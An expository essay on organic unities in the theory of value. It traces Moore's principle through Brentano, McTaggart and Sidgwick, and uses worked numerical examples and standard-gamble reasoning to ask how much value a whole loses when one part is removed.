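# Organic unities: when the value of a whole differs from the sum of its parts

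## Adding up value, and what one missing part can cost

In the theory of value, an organic unity is a whole whose intrinsic value differs from the sum of the values its parts would have on their own. The British philosopher G. E. Moore gave the term this meaning in 1903 in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, where he warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Philosophers still disagree about whether such wholes exist, and those who believe in them disagree about where the extra value comes from and how large it can be.

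The size of the loss matters for a claim made in some writing about the long-run future, that a future with everything people value except one thing would be worth almost nothing. How much of its value does a whole lose when one part is removed and the rest stays, and do the positions that philosophers and decision theorists have taken on that question support the claim? The ten relevant cases are seven thought experiments, one measured health scale and two imagined futures, so most of the evidence is people's considered judgements about which outcomes would be better than others.

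### Good for its own sake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces intrinsic value, the value a thing has for its own sake, with a series of questions. Someone asked why it is good to help people in need will likely answer that it satisfies their needs. Asked what is good about that, they may say that it brings those people pleasure. The answers eventually end at something that "just is" good. The earlier steps have instrumental value, because they are good for what they lead to, but they add nothing to the total. If someone found a way to the same pleasure that skipped a few steps, the world would be no worse.

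Some authors prefer the term "final value", because they think a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. If the pen is valuable for its own sake, that is because of its history. Being good also differs from being good *for* someone. A villain's good health is good for the villain, but one might deny that it makes the world better.

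Moore judged a thing's intrinsic value by asking how good it would be if it existed entirely alone. A good "worth 10 alone" would score 10 on this test. Mark Schroeder, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value*, points out that the test is reliable only if a thing keeps the same value in every setting, and some philosophers deny that it does.

A part of a good whole is easy to confuse with a means to it, since the whole may need both. If a listener takes a bus to a concert, the bus is a means to hearing the music, which would have been worth just as much if she had walked. The slow movement is a part of the music, and removing it leaves a different whole, perhaps a much poorer one. Moore drew this distinction and added that a part may have no more intrinsic value by itself than a means has. Many parts are also means. For example, a friendship is part of a good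 life and also keeps a person cheerful at work. To find out what the friendship contributes as a part, one has to imagine it gone and the cheerfulness still there.

### Summation

Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, begins with summation, the simplest account of how the value of a life relates to the value of its days, on which a life is worth the sum of what its days are worth. If a life has a thousand days worth 5 each, losing any one of them takes 5 from a total of 5,000, whatever the other days held. Chappell, in *Value Holism*, also asks how the value of a society relates to that of its members, and notes that utilitarians have traditionally added up the parts in both cases.

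An objection is that the order of the days counts too. Two lives could have days that add up to the same amount of value, with one life improving to the end and the other getting steadily worse. Many people think the improving life is better, and if they are right, a life is an organic unity. Heathwood, citing Fred Feldman, sets out the possible reply that improvement tends to have good effects, which may explain the intuition away. But the equal totals already take any such effects into account, so the reply has to be that people don't keep the totals equal when they imagine the two lives, and implicitly give the improving one extra hope and the declining one extra dread. That is plausible but hard to prove, and the same problem may affect many thought experiments of this type.

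Summation also needs a rule about which parts to count. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a whole consists of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, so its total value should be 60. But each pair of goods is also a part of the whole, and the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50. Counting them too would give an absurd total of 180. Defenders of summation therefore add up only the parts with "basic" intrinsic value. Michael Zimmerman proposes, roughly, that a state has basic intrinsic value when it has intrinsic value and none of its smaller parts does.

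In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz argues that the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features, while admitting that this view seems unpopular in both ethics and economics. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, casts doubt on Moore's principle.

### Measuring a loss

The share of value lost is the fraction of a whole's value that disappears when one part is removed. If the whole is worth *W* and the remainder is worth *R*, the share is (*W* − *R*) / *W*. This formula makes sense only if value is measured on a scale with a real zero and meaningful ratios.

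The proportion by which a temperature falls depends on the scale used. When the air cools from 20 to 10 degrees Celsius, the number halves. In Fahrenheit it drops from 68 to 50, or about a quarter. In kelvins, which start from the lowest possible temperature, it drops from 293 to 283, or about 3%. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, which measure differences properly but have zeros set by convention. Length is measured on a ratio scale, which has an arbitrary unit but a zero that is not arbitrary. As Penn State's *Interval and Ratio Levels* points out, zero metres and zero feet are the same length.

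Whether value has a true zero is an open question. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, argues that calling some level of well-being zero does not make it zero, any more than the freezing point of water is an absence of temperature. Lengths have a true sum because laying two rods end to end produces a length equal to the sum of theirs. Nebel looks for a similar operation on lives and finds that every candidate carries controversial commitments about what is good. Organic unities raise a further problem. If putting goods together always meant adding their numbers, no whole could be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, so adopting such a scale would simply assume that Moore was wrong.

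We can get around this by using gambles to assign numbers to whole outcomes, without assuming anything about how their parts combine. Future A is usually defined as worth half as much as future B if having A for certain is exactly as good as an even gamble between B and a future worth nothing. The gamble is worth ½ × B + ½ × 0, which is half of B. The post *How hard to achieve is eutopia* uses this definition, with human extinction as the future worth nothing.

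*Better Futures* (2025), a set of essays by the research organisation Forethought on how good the future could be, extends it to any fraction. Extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1. Another future has value *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best future and extinction otherwise. The share of value lost, compared with the best future, is then 1 − *p*.

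The numbers exist only if the ranking of prospects meets four conditions, which Forethought takes from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Any two prospects are comparable.
- If one prospect is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- For any future ranked between the best and extinction, some probability makes the gamble exactly as good as that future.
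- Mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into two others leaves their order unchanged.

Forethought grants that a moral view can break these conditions without being obviously unreasonable, for instance by leaving some outcomes unranked. On such a view, there may be no number to take a share of. The theorem by itself also gives only an interval scale. Forethought chooses to put extinction at zero, so Nebel's warning applies. The result is a share of the distance between extinction and the best future, which is a good thing to measure as long as it isn't mistaken for a share of an absolute quantity.

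Under this definition, saying that a future "loses most of its value" is also a strong claim. If a future has lost more than half its value, a 50% chance of the full version and a 50% chance of extinction is better than the flawed future for certain. Forethought adds that someone might hope for such a gamble and still think it wrong to take, because it imposes an enormous risk on other people.

Health economists use the same device, called the "standard gamble", with real respondents. Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, surveyed 302 members of the British public. In one task the sure option was ten years of life with seizures caused by a brain tumour, and the gamble was between ten years of perfect health and a painless death within a week. On a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1,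 the value of the seizure state is the chance of perfect health at which a respondent finds the two options equally good. A life with one seizure a year, of a kind in which the patient stays aware, had an average value of 0.504. Respondents in effect treated the seizures and their wider effects on daily life as removing about half the value of perfect health. Individual answers varied widely. When the same people valued single seizures in a two-step version of the gamble, the standard deviations were about 0.37 to 0.38.

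*A systematic review of minimum important changes for generic multi-attribute utility instruments* notes that some health scales run below zero to allow for states worse than death. On these scales, a loss can exceed 100% of the starting value.

There is some evidence that answers to these gambles do not reflect one stable quantity. *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities* compared the standard gamble with a related procedure that should give the same scale if people's preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The standard gamble gave substantially higher values, and so smaller losses. This counts against the conditions as a description of how people choose. It is weaker evidence against Forethought's use of them, because Forethought applies them to which prospects are better, and people can mistakenly choose the worse prospect.

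### Four goods

Suppose a world contains four goods, each worth 10 alone, and nothing else of value. The goods do not overlap, none of them is a means to another, and a world without any of them is worth 0. If one good disappears, the loss in value depends on how much the four were worth together.

| | All four goods | Any three | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 40 | 30 | 25% |
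| Having all four adds 60 | 100 | 30 | 70% |
| Having all four subtracts 20 | 20 | 30 | none: the total rises by half |

Gambles make the percentages easier to judge. Under summation, having three goods for certain is exactly as good as a 75% chance of having all four and otherwise nothing. If the full set adds 60, a 30% chance is enough. Anyone who would need much better odds than that to consider the gamble as good as three goods for certain should doubt that the full set adds as much as 60. If the full set subtracts 20, removing one good is an improvement. C. D. Broad gave a similar example of two tunes that are each pleasing but make a cacophony when played together.

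All three rows fit a world of four goods, and the last two are both organic unities, so Moore's principle alone doesn't determine the size or direction of the change. Moore himself found "no regular proportion" between the value of a whole and the sum of the values of its parts.

The loss also depends on how much of the bonus remains when one good is missing. The 70% figure assumes that the extra 60 depends on the complete set. If any three of the goods together still carried a bonus of 40, the total would fall from 100 to 70, a loss of only 30%, although the four goods would be just as much an organic unity as before. Where the bonus does need the complete set, the first loss is by far the largest, and removing a second good reduces the total from 30 to 20, a loss of a third.

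Losing a large share of the value also doesn't mean that the missing good was worth a lot. It was worth 10 alone, and the other 60 came from the combination. Removing any one of the four goods would lose 70% of the value, and four times 70% is 280%, so these percentages cannot be each good's own share of the total. Under summation they can be, because removing any one good loses 25%, and four times 25% is exactly 100%.

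The share of value lost also depends on how much else is in the world. If the world also contains things worth 900, whose value doesn't depend on the four goods, the same loss of 70 takes the total from 1,000 to 930, or 7%. A whole future can lose most of its value with one element only if the bonus that disappears is large compared with the value of everything else in that future.

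## The consciousness of a beautiful object: where Moore's principle came from

Moore's first example of an organic unity, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, is the consciousness of a beautiful object. He thought this experience has great intrinsic value. The object has much less if nobody is conscious of it, and Moore noted that people commonly give it none. The rest of the value can't come from consciousness alone, because being conscious of a blank wall or a bus timetable is worth very little.

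To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose that a landscape is worth 1 when nobody sees it, a blank wall is worth 0, seeing the landscape is worth 100 and looking at the wall is worth 2. If the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, consciousness must be worth 99 to bring the landscape's 1 up to 100. Looking at the wall should then be worth 99, not 2. If we work from the wall instead, consciousness is worth 2, and seeing the landscape should be worth only 3.

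Giving consciousness a different value would not make the sums work, because it is part of both experiences and cancels out when we subtract one from the other. If values add, the landscape must be better than the wall by the same amount whether or not anyone is looking, but here it is better by 1 when unseen and by 98 when seen. Giving the wall a large negative value would make the two differences equal, but Moore pointed out that the object of a nearly worthless experience can be as close to neutral as we like. The argument only compares differences, so it doesn't depend on value having a true zero.

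Moore thought the same was true of many other combinations. Two good things can form a whole immensely better than their sum, and so can a good thing and an indifferent one. Two bad things can form a whole much worse than their sum. It even seemed to him that a whole made entirely of indifferent things could have great value. He was less sure that adding something bad could improve a good whole, but he didn't rule it out.

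The landscape argument assumes that the same ingredient, consciousness, is present in both experiences. Moore later divided such experiences further, into an awareness of the object's beautiful qualities and an emotion towards them. In *Moore in the Middle*, Hurka (2003) objects to that kind of division because he thinks admiring something is a single attitude, whose object makes it the attitude it is. He adds that Moore could have learned this from the philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Franz Brentano*).

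If Hurka is right, a defender of summation can treat seeing the landscape as one good worth 99, add 1 for the landscape itself, and get 100. Moore's first example therefore doesn't refute summation by itself. Moore seems to have known that readers might reject the example, since he said it would illustrate what he meant either way.

### What Moore kept from the idealists

Moore took the word "organic" from philosophers influenced by Hegel. Hurka writes in *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing* that idealists such as T. H. Green, F. H. Bradley and Bernard Bosanquet dominated British moral philosophy before 1900. Moore complained that people who called a whole organic were treating several different ideas as one.

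One of these was mutual dependence. In an old Roman fable, the belly and the other parts of the body need each other to survive. Moore agreed that living bodies work like this, but two things can keep each other in existence without either having any value. The parts of a painting don't keep each other in existence, yet losing one may ruin the picture. Moore kept the idea about the value of wholes and proposed to use "organic" for nothing else.

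The idealists also held that a part has no nature or meaning apart from its whole, and Moore called this self-contradictory. The sentence "this arm is part of a body" is informative only if "arm" already refers to a thing, so that being part of a body is a further fact about it. If belonging to the body were included in what the arm is, the body would be part of the arm, which is one of its own parts.

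An idealist could point to a severed arm, which is plainly not what it was. Moore replied that the dead arm has lost the properties that depended causally on the body and has kept the others unchanged. A living arm without a body can be imagined without contradiction, even if the laws of nature prevent one from existing.

Moore thought a confusion about value made the idealist doctrine attractive. People say that an arm has great value as part of a body and none on its own, and then conclude that the arm must be a different thing in each case. Moore answered that the value belongs to the body and never belonged to the arm, just as two stones are two in number though neither stone is two. Having value merely as a part is "equivalent to having no value at all".

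Bradley had stated the principle about value long before Moore. Hurka finds it in Bradley's *Ethical Studies*, and again in *Appearance and Reality*, where Bradley used it against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good. Bradley accepted the principle because he took unity itself to be the fundamental value. If two well-unified things enter a relation that unifies them further, there is more unity than when they were apart, and so more value.

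The two men disagreed about whether the value of a whole can be calculated from its parts. On the idealist view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* describes it, the parts lose their identities and values in the larger whole, so nobody can work out its value from them. Moore thought that the parts keep both, which makes the calculation possible.

Moore's contemporary Hastings Rashdall, who also believed that there are many goods besides pleasure, called the principle "a new and striking way of stating a very old truth". Hurka agrees that the truth was old. Rashdall had suggested that virtue is not good unless the virtuous person takes pleasure in it. Hurka also finds organic unities in a plausible reading of John Stuart Mill, on which reading poetry without pleasure is worth nothing, but reading it with pleasure is worth more than an equally pleasant game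 of pushpin. Hurka still considers Moore's statement of the principle immensely important, because it was much clearer than any before it and left out the idealists' claims about the nature of parts.

### Brentano's sums

In a lecture to the Vienna Law Society in 1889, Brentano defined the good as whatever it is right to love, and he held that a sum of goods is always better than any of the goods that make it up. Seeing a whole painting is better than seeing part of it equally well, and an hour of joy is better than a moment of the same joy. These claims about order imply that losing a good part always makes things worse, but not how much worse. Brentano thought that real measurement was impossible in such matters.

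Moore had finished *Principia Ethica* before he read Brentano's lecture in English translation, so he did not get his principle from Brentano, even by disagreeing with him. Moore (1903) reviewed the published lecture under its own title, *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, and praised it as far better than any other discussion of the principles of ethics he knew. He then attacked its assumption that one thing can be better than another only by having more good parts or fewer bad ones.

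Moore began by noting that a greater pleasure in a very beautiful thing is sometimes better than a smaller one. If only good parts can make a whole better, the extra pleasure must be good in itself and good wherever it occurs. But a great pleasure in something bad seems worse than a slight pleasure in the same thing. Moore concluded that a thing can be better or worse than another without containing more good or bad parts. In the lecture, Brentano had refused to count joy in what is bad as a good, so he would probably have agreed with Moore about the example. But he needed a way to reconcile that refusal with his rule about parts.

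According to a translator's note that Moore reported, Brentano no longer thought it true by analysis that one good plus another is preferable to either alone. Moore observed that this left open whether Brentano still believed that two goods are in fact always better than one.

In notes that his followers published after his death, Brentano keeps summation as the general rule but allows two exceptions, one for variety and one for progress from worse to better. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm later took up the exception for variety. As for progress, Brentano preferred it to the same goods in the reverse order, as many people prefer a life that improves to one that declines. It is hard to say when he arrived at these exceptions. Brentano (1952), a posthumous book on ethics, draws on notes for lectures he gave in Vienna between 1876 and 1894, so parts of it may be older than the 1889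 lecture. Some of the early editors of his papers also combined separate texts into what they considered complete works, a practice that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats with some suspicion.

### One thing at a time

Moore called his test of imagining a thing alone the method of isolation. Moore's *The Ideal* (1903), the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, recommends it as a protection against two mistakes. One is to treat something as good in itself because we can't do without it, when it is only a means. If we imagine a world containing nothing else, we can see that the thing is worthless. The other mistake is to assume that if one part of a whole has no value, all the value must be in the remaining parts. In Moore's example, an enjoyment would be worth nothing without the pleasure in it, but the same amount of pleasure alone may be worth much less than the enjoyment. He used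 this point against Henry Sidgwick's argument for hedonism.

Moore applied the test to beauty by describing two worlds that no human being could ever see. One had mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other was a single heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful world to exist. But in *The Ideal* he granted that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with the consciousness of beauty, and in his 1912 book *Ethics* he implicitly gave up the judgement that the beautiful world was better. His principle doesn't depend on that judgement, because a part with no value of its own can still be essential to a valuable whole.

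The test is limited because we can hardly imagine a world containing consciousness of nothing at all. In his first example, Moore avoided this problem by keeping the consciousness the same and changing the object, so the objection that the consciousness changes too is serious.

The test also works only if a part keeps its value in every setting, and Moore held that it does: a part has "exactly the same value" inside a valuable whole as outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to his strict view of intrinsic value, on which a thing's value can depend only on its intrinsic properties. Relations to other things are not intrinsic properties, so entering a whole can't change a part's value. Any difference between the value of the whole and the summed value of its parts must then belong to the whole. This is the holistic account of organic unities. On the rival conditional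 account, the parts can change value, and Hurka shows that the two accounts can always give the same total.

### Parts plus the whole

Moore distinguished the value a thing has "as a whole" from the value it has "on the whole". Value as a whole arises only from the combination of the parts. Value on the whole is the total, which we get by adding the value as a whole to the values of the parts. Moore put this in words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplies a formula. If two things are worth *a* and *b* on their own, and their combination has value *c* as a whole, then

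value on the whole = *a* + *b* + *c*.

In the example of the four goods, the extra 60 and the deduction of 20 were both values as a whole. Moore also used the distinction to explain how punishment might improve a situation even though the pain remains bad.

The formula risks being empty. If we first judge what a whole is worth, and then define *c* as whatever value its parts don't explain, the formula will fit every possible judgement and predict none. It becomes useful only with a rule about when the extra value appears. Moore's account of beauty in *The Ideal* contains such rules.

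Moore thought that appreciating something beautiful requires both an awareness of its beautiful qualities and an appropriate emotion. He asked what value the emotion excited by Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would have if the person feeling it were not conscious of any of the notes. He also thought it was not enough to hear every note, even with the right emotion, without noticing any melody or harmony. In his view, the awareness and the emotion each have little or no value without the other, so removing either would destroy nearly all the value of the experience. That loss is large enough to support any claim about how much a missing part can matter, but it is limited to one experience.

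Moore also thought that, compared with merely imagining a beautiful object, believing in it makes the experience of admiring it much better if the belief is true and worse if it is false. To separate this from the practical disadvantages of being wrong, he imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, none of which exists. The person never discovers the illusion, so it never leads to disappointment. Moore judged a universe containing only this person to be greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and company were real. He also judged that the difference was larger than the value of the missing objects could explain, at least for lifeless scenery, which is worth so little by itself.

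This supports organic unities better than his first example does, because the enjoyment can stay the same while the world outside it changes. The table lists invented values for the four possibilities, counting the belief itself as worth nothing.

| | Enjoyment | Landscape | Value as a whole | Value on the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landscape is real and the viewer believes in it | 40 | 2 | 30 | 72 |
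| The landscape is real but the viewer merely imagines it | 40 | 2 | 0 | 42 |
| There is no landscape and the viewer merely imagines it | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| There is no landscape but the viewer believes in it | 40 | 0 | −20 | 20 |

If the landscape disappears but the viewer still believes in it, the total falls from 72 to 20, a loss of 72%, although the landscape was worth only 2 by itself. If the belief disappears and the landscape stays, the loss is 42%, and if both disappear, it is 44%. With these numbers, losing both is much less bad than losing only the landscape, because the viewer is no longer deceived. The share of value lost when a part disappears can therefore depend heavily on what happens to the other parts.

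The rule also lets us calculate the value of situations we haven't judged before. Suppose three people enjoy the same real landscape and believe in it. Their enjoyment is worth 120, the landscape 2, and the three true beliefs add 90, for a total of 212. If the landscape vanishes and all three are deceived, the total falls to 60. Moore could work out both totals from the case of a single viewer, as long as the three viewers don't also form a larger whole with a value of its own. An idealist who thought that parts lose their separate values in the whole would have to judge each situation from scratch.

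The calculation's worth depends on the judgement about illusions, for which Moore's only evidence was careful reflection. A hedonist would give the true belief no extra value. Hurka suspects that in some cases the presence of a belief matters more than its truth, but he finds Moore's view here more plausible than Moore's division of attitudes into parts. He supports it with a case adapted from Derek Parfit, in which someone devotes a life to preserving Venice. Many people think it is better if Venice survives because of those efforts than if the same efforts make no difference and Venice survives anyway. Only the connection between the efforts and the city differs between the two versions, so if the first is better, adding up the value of the efforts and the city can't explain why.

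Moore concluded from his principle that a whole lacking certain goods might be better than one containing every good thing, even though the latter has the largest sum of parts. This counts against treating every missing good as a disaster. He thought it possible that the best whole of all contains none of the goods we know, though he said that nobody could be entitled to assert this. He also criticised philosophers' descriptions of heaven for leaving out great goods when nothing seems to be gained by the omission. He objected that such a heaven is not the best we can imagine, which is a much weaker charge than that it would be worth almost nothing.

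### McTaggart's separate values

J. M. E. McTaggart, a philosopher at Moore's Cambridge college, was an idealist who believed that everything that exists forms a single unity. But in *The Individualism of Value*, McTaggart (1908) argued that value has no such unity. He began from the premise that only conscious beings and their conscious states are good or bad for their own sake. The universe as a whole is not a conscious being, so it is neither good nor bad.

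McTaggart allowed people to keep calling the universe good in a looser sense. We can say that one town is more drunken than another, although a town can't get drunk, because we mean the total or average drunkenness of its inhabitants. In the same way, we can add up the values of all conscious beings and call the result the value of the universe. Even if the universe were a person, and every human mind a part of that person, he would have added each person's value to the total separately.

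He applied the argument to love, which many idealists thought was a good shared between people. If A and B love each other, it is good that A loves and good that B loves. The relation between them is neither a conscious being nor a state of one, since two people can't have the same state. So there are two goods, and the relation adds nothing to their total value.

McTaggart rejected organic unities only between the states of different people. He granted that two features of one person's state may be worth more or less together than apart. He could therefore accept Moore's claim that awareness and emotion are worth far more together, because both belong to the same mind.

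The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on its premise, which McTaggart openly assumed. He was certain that the unseen beautiful world would have no value, and he admitted that he could no more argue for this than Moore could argue for the opposite. He did improve the example by pointing out that people might know a world exists without ever seeing it. That knowledge might have some value, so the test should use a world that nobody knows about in any way.

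McTaggart supported his premise by observing that nearly everyone who tries to define the good finds it in pleasure, virtue or self-realisation, all of which require conscious beings. But someone can agree that nothing would matter in a universe without minds and still care about how goods are spread among the minds there are. Such a person might prefer a world in which two people have 50 each to a world in which one has 100 and the other has nothing. McTaggart's premise rules this out, because a distribution is not a conscious state, but the agreement he appealed to is compatible with it and so gives his conclusion much less support than he needed.

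Being loved also raises a problem for McTaggart. He suggested that if being loved is good in itself, the value belongs to the state of the person who is loved. But people can be loved without knowing it, and their consciousness may then be no different. McTaggart could deny that unnoticed love is good for its own sake, or he could say that it makes the loved person better as a conscious being. On the second view, if A loves B, removing A would remove both the value of A's loving and the value of B's being loved. So even if we add up people's values separately, losing one person could reduce the total by more than that person's own value.

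Even if McTaggart was right, a future could lose most of its value by losing one element. Suppose that a billion people would each have a life worth 100, but some good is missing from every life. If each life is an organic unity that is worth only 30 without that good, their total value also falls by 70%. But on McTaggart's view, if only one of the billion lives lacked the good, the total could not fall by much unless that lack also changed other people's lives.

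## A world without pleasure: what follows when one part is indispensable

Moore used his principle against Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian of the late nineteenth century, who had taught him at Cambridge. Moore wrote in his 1898 fellowship dissertation that his ethical views obviously owed a great deal to Sidgwick. Sidgwick thought that conscious life without any pleasure would have no value, and he took this to support hedonism. Moore was willing to grant the first claim for the sake of argument, but he denied that hedonism follows from it.

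### Sidgwick's process of elimination

In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick asked whether each of the things people value would be worth having by itself, starting with things outside the mind. He wrote that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature if no one could ever contemplate it. A living body, considered only as a collection of moving particles, also seemed to him neither good nor bad. He concluded that whatever is good about life must lie in consciousness.

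But some consciousness is painful. Sidgwick said that if all life were as undesirable as some portions of his own had been, he would think it bad to preserve life at all. He concluded that only desirable consciousness can be good. He divided consciousness into feelings, cognitions (such as knowing or perceiving something) and volitions (acts of will). He thought we would find a cognition completely neutral if we considered it without the feeling that normally comes with it and ignored whether it was true. He said the same of volitions, so only feelings could make consciousness desirable.

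People sometimes prefer a painful truth to a comfortable fiction. Sidgwick's explanation was that they are choosing a relation between their minds and the world, rather than a state of consciousness. If they later learn that the supposed truth was false, they will think they chose wrongly, although the discovery can't change what the experience was like.

Sidgwick then had to show that such relations are not good for their own sake, and he gave three reasons. When he reflected calmly, he could justify caring about truth or freedom only by the happiness they bring. Common-sense praise for things also seemed to him roughly proportional to the pleasure they produce. Finally, anyone who adds other goods to pleasure needs a standard for comparing them all, and he had looked for one without success.

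Sidgwick used the word "pleasure" for any feeling that people find desirable while they are having it. A world without pleasure in this sense contains no feeling that anyone finds desirable, so it is fairly easy to agree that it would be worthless.

### Two parts that are both necessary

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) replied that Sidgwick had shown at most that happiness is part of what is good. Even if contemplating a beautiful thing without enjoying it is worth nothing, the contemplation may be just as necessary as the pleasure.

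Suppose awareness of beauty without pleasure is worth 0, the pleasure without the awareness is worth 5, and the two together are worth 100. Taking away the pleasure then removes all the value, and taking away the awareness removes 95% of it. As with the four goods, these losses can't be each part's share of the total, because they add up to 195%. The parts' separate values add up to only 5, and Moore calls the other 95 the value of the enjoyment "as a whole".

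Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, mentions a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of limited use separately. Taking away the knife removes most of the pair's usefulness, but that doesn't mean the fork contributed little to it.

Moore complained that Sidgwick asked what contemplation would be worth without pleasure but never asked what pleasure would be worth if a person were conscious of nothing else. Moore thought that even the greatest quantity of such pleasure would not be very good.

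Moore had already used a similar test from Plato's dialogue *Philebus*. Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would accept a life of the greatest pleasures without memory, knowledge or any awareness of being pleased, and Protarchus is left with nothing to say. Moore inferred that pleasure is comparatively worthless without consciousness of it. If being indispensable made something the only good, this test would make consciousness the only good, but Moore concluded only that consciousness must be part of what is good.

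This reply shows that Sidgwick's inference is invalid, but hedonism could still be true. A hedonist can insist that the pleasure is worth 100 wherever it occurs, and that awareness of beauty is only a means to it. Moore tested this in *Intrinsic Value*, a chapter of his 1912 book *Ethics*, by comparing a drunkard who is intensely pleased to be breaking crockery with someone who fully appreciates *King Lear*. If the two feel equal pleasure, a hedonist has to say that their states of mind are equally good, whatever the pleasure is about. Moore thought this was obviously false, though he admitted that neither side could prove its case.

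Sidgwick had a possible explanation for such judgements. He thought people are happier when they pursue truth and beauty for their own sakes, so it is useful for them to value these things independently of pleasure. We may find it hard to stop valuing them this way when we imagine the drunkard, even though the example makes the pleasures equal.

We can also infer little from the example about the size of the difference. The drunkard's state is worth 5 on the numbers above, if the crockery adds nothing to the pleasure. A 10% chance of the *Lear* experience, with no experience otherwise, would then be better than the certainty of the drunkard's evening. Someone can agree that *Lear* is better and still find that gamble much too unfavourable. That person should give pleasure a higher value, which would make the loss from removing the awareness of beauty smaller.

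### Why the wrong inference looks like arithmetic

*Intrinsic Value* also explains why people naturally move from "nothing is good without pleasure" to "only pleasure adds value". Call the pleasure in some good whole *A*, and everything else in it *B*. If nothing is good without pleasure, *B* alone has no goodness. It then seems impossible for *A* and *B* together to be better than *A* alone, because we have only added something worthless.

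Moore pointed out that this depends on a general assumption:

value of *A* and *B* together − value of *A* = value of *B*.

Even if knowledge (*B*) is worth 0 on its own, a world with both pleasure (*A*) and knowledge may be worth more than the pleasure alone. When *A* and *B* exist together, they also stand in some relation to each other, and we can't work out how good that relation is by adding the value of *A* to the value of *B*. Someone can therefore believe that a world without pleasure has no value, and also that knowledge would improve a world that already contains pleasure, even if it added no more pleasure.

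By 1912 Moore was unsure whether every good thing must contain some pleasure, but it seemed to him that every good thing must contain both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. If so, at least two kinds of ingredient are indispensable. Moore added that many bad states of mind also contain both, so having both does not guarantee a good result.

### The indispensability argument

The philosopher Noah Lemos discusses a general version of this reasoning under the name "the Indispensability Argument". It starts from the claim that some type of good is indispensable and concludes that it is the only good. Pluralism, the view that several types of thing are good for their own sake, would then be false. The argument proves too much, because if two types of good are both indispensable, it implies that each is the only good.

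Lemos responds that a whole can defeat the value of one of its parts. Roughly, this happens when a good thing belongs to a whole that isn't good, although nothing else in the whole is bad enough to outweigh it. A pluralist can say that knowledge is good, but that a life without any pleasure defeats its value. On this view, pleasure is indispensable but not the only good.

Lemos is concerned with what a life or a world needs to be *very* good, which is a weaker requirement than Sidgwick's. Suppose a life with everything is worth 100 and a life must reach 80 to count as very good. A good whose removal lowers the value by 25 is indispensable in this sense, although three-quarters of the value remains. Calling a good indispensable therefore doesn't specify how much value would be lost without it.

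One objection to Moore's principle is that the supposed parts of an organic unity are too incomplete to have any value. If we know only that someone is pleased, and not what about, perhaps we can't say whether this is good. Zimmerman calls such states "evaluatively inadequate". If he is right, the parts have no values to add up, so there is no sum for the whole to differ from. Lemos (2015) replies in *A Defense of Organic Unities* that we can consider two of these bare states by themselves and see that we ought to prefer one for its own sake. This would be hard to explain if neither had any value.

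Lemos's reply is plausible, but the share of value lost doesn't depend on it. To find that share, we compare a whole life with pleasure to a whole life without it, and we can describe both in as much detail as we like. Another objection is that organic unities don't matter to ethical theory because nobody can measure intrinsic value precisely. But whether pleasure is the only good matters a great deal, and Lemos's answer requires only that we can tell a very good life from one that isn't.

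### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often take two cases that differ in a single factor and attribute any difference in value to that factor. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls these "contrast arguments". In an example by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, but finds the child already drowning and watches. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

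Even if we agree about the two men, the conclusion follows only if a factor has the same weight everywhere. Kagan objects that factors don't have to combine by addition. They may multiply, or one may determine whether another counts at all, so a difference that has no effect in the bathroom could matter elsewhere.

We can apply this to Sidgwick's argument by giving pleasure and the awareness of beauty levels from 0 to 10. All three rules in the table give a total of 100 when both are at 10.

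| Rule for the total value | Both at 10 | No pleasure | No awareness | Pleasure cut to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × pleasure + 5 × awareness | 100 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Pleasure × awareness | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 × awareness if there is any pleasure, otherwise 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under the second rule, which resembles some that decision theorists use to score health, a single comparison can overstate or understate the importance of pleasure. When awareness is at 10, removing the pleasure lowers the total value by 100, so pleasure looks like the only thing that matters. But it looks irrelevant when awareness is at 0, because adding pleasure then adds no value.

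The second and third rules also give the same result when either good disappears completely. But if pleasure falls by half, the total falls by half under the second rule and stays the same under the third. A thought experiment about a world with no pleasure therefore can't show how much value would be lost if there were merely less of it.

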